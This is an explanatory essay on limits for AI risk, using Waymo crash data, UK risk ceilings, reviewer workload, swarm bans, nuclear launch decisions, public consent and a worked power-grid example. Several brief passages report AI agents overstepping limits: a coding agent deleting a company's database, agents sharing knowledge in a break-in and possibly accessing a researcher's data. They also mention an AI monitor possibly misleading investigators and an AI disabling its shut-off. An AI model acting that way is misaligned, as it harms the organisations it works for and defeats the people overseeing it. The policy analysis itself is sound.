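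Independent researchers also found that the cars were safer overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles. The results for San Francisco depend heavily on the measure. IIHS found only 35% fewer such crashes there, its smallest reduction in any city, while Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction.

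In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

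Neither safety comparison covered freeways. Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected the results even if the comparisons had included freeways. A crash rate leaves out near misses, which may be the only warning before a disaster.

An average can also hide the danger of an activity it includes. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, while a driverless fleet has 0.8 on streets and two on freeways. If both do 90% of their driving on streets, the fleet has 75% fewer injury crashes per mile overall, even though its rate on freeways is twice that of human drivers.

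Software can also repeat one mistake across a whole fleet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes seven Waymo cars driving between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May. All 3,871 cars in the recall had the same fault. Waymo updated the software on all of its driverless cars by 29 June, but some still entered construction zones in November.

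In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on a single average, but ignoring the comparison with people could lead to more deaths. A better rule would require the AI system to outperform people in each setting, and would count near misses and fleet-wide faults. California did something similar when it stopped freeway rides but let Waymo continue on city streets.

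A lower error rate can lead to more harm if AI increases the number of decisions. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) describes a hypothetical drug regulator that wrongly approves 0.1% of 1,000 applications a year, or one harmful drug. AI cuts the error rate to 0.01% but raises the number of applications to 100,000, so the regulator now approves ten harmful drugs a year.

The example leaves out the benefits of the other drugs, which might outweigh the harm. Volume also has to increase by a very large amount before total harm rises. At Waymo's reported rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

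### A ceiling on yearly risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, uses fixed numbers instead of a comparison with people. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the company reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable. Khlaaf and Myers West note that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, also proposed a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for nuclear power, because people accept risks of that size in everyday life.

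Suppose an AI system controls the valves at a chemical plant, and each of the plant's 400 neighbours has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. This risk is below the ceiling, but the company still has to look for ways to reduce it. A separate shut-off system would reduce the risk by 90% and last 20 years, so it would prevent 0.36 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £720,000.

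British law requires a company to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company would probably have to install the safety system if it cost £1 million, but not if it cost £10 million. If the law set only a ceiling on risk, the company could stop improving safety as soon as the risk fell below 1 in 10,000.

The method is much harder to use when nobody knows the probability. If engineers can say only that the neighbours' risk lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5 million, that risk could be unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. Operating experience would narrow the range only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a plant has a fatal accident less than once in 10,000 years, engineers would need about 30,000 years of combined operation without one, from plants all using the same version of the software.

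A regulator can respond by treating an unknown risk as unacceptable until the company shows otherwise. The company can then add protection it knows how to test. Suppose the AI system might give a dangerous command up to once a year. A mechanical shut-off system that fails once in 10,000 attempts would limit accidents to one in 10,000 years, even if nobody understood the AI well. This works only if the AI system cannot disable or bypass the shut-off system.

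A limit on each person's risk also doesn't distinguish between many separate deaths and a single catastrophe. In a country of 60 million people, a yearly risk of 1 in a million per person could mean 60 separate deaths every year, or one event in a million years that kills everyone. HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. Neither limit covers a gradual loss of human influence, because that might not kill anyone.

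### Enough time and attention

A regulator can set a rule that protects the time people need to intervene without knowing how often the AI system makes mistakes. For example, it could require the harm window to be at least twice the response time that people met in 95% of drills. If that response time was four minutes, the system could take only actions that people could still stop or reverse eight minutes later.

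The margin has to be based on people's slow responses, because an average hides the occasions when they arrive too late. The margin also adds delay. Nobody can measure the harm window of an unforeseen action, so a company can make the agent wait for approval before it does anything unfamiliar.

Time alone is not enough if reviewers have too many cases. Naito proposes limiting the flow of work with four measures:

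- a daily maximum number of AI-assisted cases for each reviewer
- a ban on approving several cases at once
- regular changes in the type of case, to keep reviewers from getting used to the AI's style
- a cap on the share of a process that AI may handle

Naito argues that the law holds people responsible, that they can check only so much AI output, and that competition pushes the volume past that limit. He also thinks that reviewers gradually accept the AI's style as normal, so they miss more errors even when paying attention. Better models could then make the problem worse. He limits the argument to decisions where errors are very costly and no mechanical test can confirm the answer. His model uses illustrative figures, and he has not measured how quickly reviewers' judgement declines.

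Naito concludes that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use in these fields will shrink. This doesn't follow from his own drug example. With an error rate of 0.01%, the regulator could review 10,000 applications a year, ten times as many as before, and still expect only one harmful approval. A company can also hire more reviewers, so a daily limit for each person doesn't necessarily limit the total. The limit does make the cost of checking rise with the amount of AI output, which removes much of the reason to overload reviewers.

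A cap on reviews can create a backlog unless submissions are also limited. Naito reports that filings at Japan's patent office rose to about 82,000 in December 2025, roughly 2.7 times the November number, and attributes the rise to AI drafting tools. If examiners could handle only the November number, one such month would leave more than 50,000 applications waiting. A higher filing fee might help examiners more than a cap on how many applications each may read.

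In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants to outlaw swarms, or large groups of agents, because he thinks people can supervise "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents shared what they had learned. A law against swarms might have prevented that.

But the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. One coding agent deleted a company's database, while 1,000 agents that can only read public documents may do little harm. A developer could also get around the law by merging ten agents into one. A ban would also prevent useful work. Davenport himself notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, although the company could not rule out that the agents had accessed a human researcher's data.

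It would be better to limit what the agents can do together. A company could stop them from sharing messages or passwords, and limit the number of serious actions that reach each reviewer. Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, but people would need to test those systems with planted examples. Platformer reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used an AI model to read the agents' records and could not rule out that it had misled them.

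### Decisions that only people may make

Some decisions may be too serious to delegate to an AI system, however well it performs in tests. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more control to an agent. A ban on delegating decisions to use nuclear weapons applies this idea to a case where a mistake could be irreversible and kill millions of people.

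False alarms strengthen the argument. Suppose an early-warning network produces one false alarm a year, while a real attack occurs once in 1,000 years. An AI system that recognised every real attack and dismissed 99% of the false alarms would still launch by mistake once a century, ten times as often as it responded to a real attack.

A person who makes errors as often as an AI system would do no better. The case for a human decision therefore depends on people having something the system lacks, such as independent evidence or a willingness to wait. Stanislav Petrov had both in 1983. A president who sees only an AI system's summary and has two minutes to respond may have neither, even if the law reserves the decision for the president.

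A country with submarines that could survive an attack on its leaders has little need to automate the decision to retaliate, because it can retaliate later. Some strategists may argue that an automatic response deters an enemy who hopes to kill a country's leaders before they can act. This argument is stronger for a country whose weapons are all vulnerable, though that country could reduce the danger by protecting its weapons and chain of command.

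Outside nuclear weapons, a ban on all irreversible actions would be too broad, because many of them do little harm. Failing to act can also be irreversible, as when a safety system does not shut down an overheating reactor. A workable ban would cover actions that could cause grave and permanent harm and exempt automatic steps towards a safe state.

### The consent of those at risk

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that experts can estimate a risk, but society should decide whether to accept it, through elected representatives, regulators and public debate. In their view, AI developers have taken over this decision by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative dangers. They draw on Starr, who thought that in a democracy an expert's role should end with measuring the effects of a risk.

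This argument is strong because developers receive much of the profit while other people bear much of the danger. The EU's code of practice, for example, lets each developer choose its own limit but requires the developer to justify it. But developers do not set every limit. In the decision about freeways, a public authority in California judged a company's technology.

Consent also matters because people accept larger risks when they choose them. Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Passengers choose the risk of riding in a driverless taxi, but the taxi can also endanger construction workers on the freeway who never agreed to that risk.

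Surveys suggest that many people want more control over AI and more caution in developing it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, more than half of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the AI experts surveyed. In a Gallup survey the same year, about 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

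These answers do not give a regulator a specific limit to enforce. Someone who favours safety rules in general might oppose a rule that doubled the price of electricity, and opinions may have changed since 2025. A majority can also accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority, or reject a technology that would save lives. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who spoke to Sataua, thinks people expect machines to be safer than human drivers. If people refuse self-driving cars that are only slightly safer, some will die in crashes that those cars would have prevented.

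An authority could decide through a public process how much risk is tolerable, while independent engineers judge whether a system stays within that limit. The people most exposed should have a chance to object, and the authority should review its decision as the technology changes. Consent given this way doesn't make a system safer, but it is a good reason for a government to enforce the limit.

### An agent on a power grid

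The five limits can conflict, for example on a power grid. In August 2003, a race condition in an Ohio utility's alarm software left its operators without working alarms for more than an hour before a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Suppose a regional utility with 2 million customers wants an AI agent to change its grid settings, including power station output and the settings of protective relays, which disconnect equipment when something goes wrong.

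The utility's engineers estimate that a local outage would leave 100,000 people without power for four hours, while a regional blackout would affect all 2 million for 50 hours and kill 100 people.

| | Local outages | Regional blackouts | Average hours without power, summed over all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | Once in 2 years | Once in 10,000 years | 210,000 a year |
| AI agent | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years | 140,000 a year |

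The agent causes a third less disruption than the human operators, so it passes a simple comparison with them. But that result depends on the estimate for regional blackouts, which is the hardest to check. If the agent caused one every 500 years, its total would rise to 240,000 hours, and the human operators would cause less disruption.

Whether the agent stays under a ceiling on yearly risk depends on whether the ceiling applies to individual risk or to large accidents. The average customer's chance of dying because of the agent is about 1 in 20 million a year, far below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But a blackout that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years happens five times as often as HSE's limit for large accidents allows. A customer who depends on a ventilator at home also faces a much higher risk than average.

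The time people have to catch a mistake depends on what the agent changes. A wrong relay setting may do nothing for weeks until a storm damages a line, so an engineer could check it before then. A sudden change in a power station's output could destabilise the grid within seconds. If the agent proposes 500 changes a day and an engineer can properly check 20, the utility needs 25 engineers or has to let the agent make some changes unchecked.

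A ban on irreversible decisions would stop the agent from disabling relays, because without them overloaded equipment can burn out, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. The ban should still let relays disconnect customers automatically when the grid is about to fail, as they already do, because waiting for a person could make the damage much worse.

Customers might accept the agent in return for lower bills, but those who depend on medical equipment might refuse, and so might people in a neighbouring region whose grid could fail too. These groups would also have to decide how to weigh different outages. Cutting power to a million people for one hour and to 1,000 people for 1,000 hours both add up to a million person-hours, but the second group goes without power for almost six weeks. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a similar distinction that Starr made between adding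 up harm and giving more weight to each extra day a person suffers.

| Limit | Decision about the agent |
|---|---|
| Less harm than people cause | Allow it, if the estimate for regional blackouts is right |
| Ceiling on yearly risk | Refuse it, because it exceeds the limit for large accidents |
| Enough time and attention | Allow only changes that engineers can check before they take effect |
| Decisions that only people may make | Allow small adjustments but not the disabling of protection |
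| Consent | Depends on who votes and how they weigh a rare disaster |

The utility could satisfy most of these limits by giving the agent less control. The agent could adjust voltages within a fixed range, but an engineer would handle larger changes, and the agent would have no control over the relays. If this made regional blackouts as rare as they are with human operators, the agent would meet the limit for large accidents and still prevent many local outages. The utility would lose some of the agent's speed, but this matters little for changes that can wait until the next day.

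The comparison with people should not decide the case alone, because an AI system could prevent a few outages each decade and still make a disaster much more likely. The limit for large accidents deserves more weight here, even though the estimate behind it is uncertain, because the utility can reduce the danger and keep most of the benefit.

### When only one side holds back

One objection to limits is that they may be pointless if rivals ignore them. A utility that employs 25 engineers to check its AI agent has higher costs than one that employs none, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The objection is strongest when speed decides the outcome and the faster side's mistakes mostly hurt others.

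The argument for relaxing safety limits to keep up with a rival is weaker when the resulting mistakes hurt the side that makes them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower safety thresholds could weaken the United States against China, because unreliable AI in military systems and infrastructure would cause errors and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. Suppose two equally strong forces each win half of their battles. If one removes its safety checks and then wins 60% of battles when its software works but only 10% when the software fails, it is worse off overall if the software fails in more than a fifth of battles.

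Khlaaf and Myers West's argument shows why a government should test its own systems before assuming that a rival gains by being less careful. A system that fails can harm its own side, as when a Patriot battery shot down an allied British aircraft in 2003. But Khlaaf and Myers West do not measure how often such failures happen, so their argument does not establish that caution is always the better choice.

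A government can also remove much of the disadvantage within its own market by applying the limit to everyone who sells there. For example, a foreign carmaker that ignores the rule on handing control back to the driver cannot get approval under that rule. This does not help a company that competes abroad and cannot restrain a foreign army.

Verification can help where each side would accept a limit if it knew the other was complying. An inspector can check a mechanical shut-off switch by looking at it, but limits on software are much harder to check because a developer can copy the software to another building or change it after the inspector leaves. Counting agents is also difficult, and records of how long people spent on a decision are useful only if nobody can alter them.

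Even a simple comparison requires information that companies may not publish. IIHS found that US companies have to report crashes involving driverless cars but not the miles the cars travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A rule that allowed only cars safer than human drivers would have to require companies to report mileage.

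Inspectors do not have to catch every violation if the penalty is high enough. In the earlier example, a payment company that dropped human review while its rival kept it gained $1 million a year. If audits caught one violation in five, a fine of more than $5 million would remove the incentive. Between states, there may be nobody who can impose such a fine, so inspectors have to discover a violation before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Annual inspections would be little use if a state could make a prohibited change in a week and use it to win a war in a month.

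Liability could make companies hold back even without frequent inspections, as compensation did for the payment companies. But the victim first has to know whose agent caused the harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes systems outside the agents, including ways to link an agent's actions to a person or legal entity. Hugging Face would have benefited from such a link in July 2026, when it disclosed an attack without knowing who was behind it.

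When a reviewer misses an error, the company that sets the workload should usually pay, rather than the reviewer. Naito warns that reviewers given more output than they can check become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Making the reviewer pay would also give the company little reason to send fewer cases.

Liability works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A safeguard that prevents the disaster for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company five times its own expected loss. Compulsory insurance could correct some of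 this, because an insurer could charge more for a dangerous system or refuse to cover it. If no insurer can cover the full loss, the government has to set the limit before the company starts using the system.
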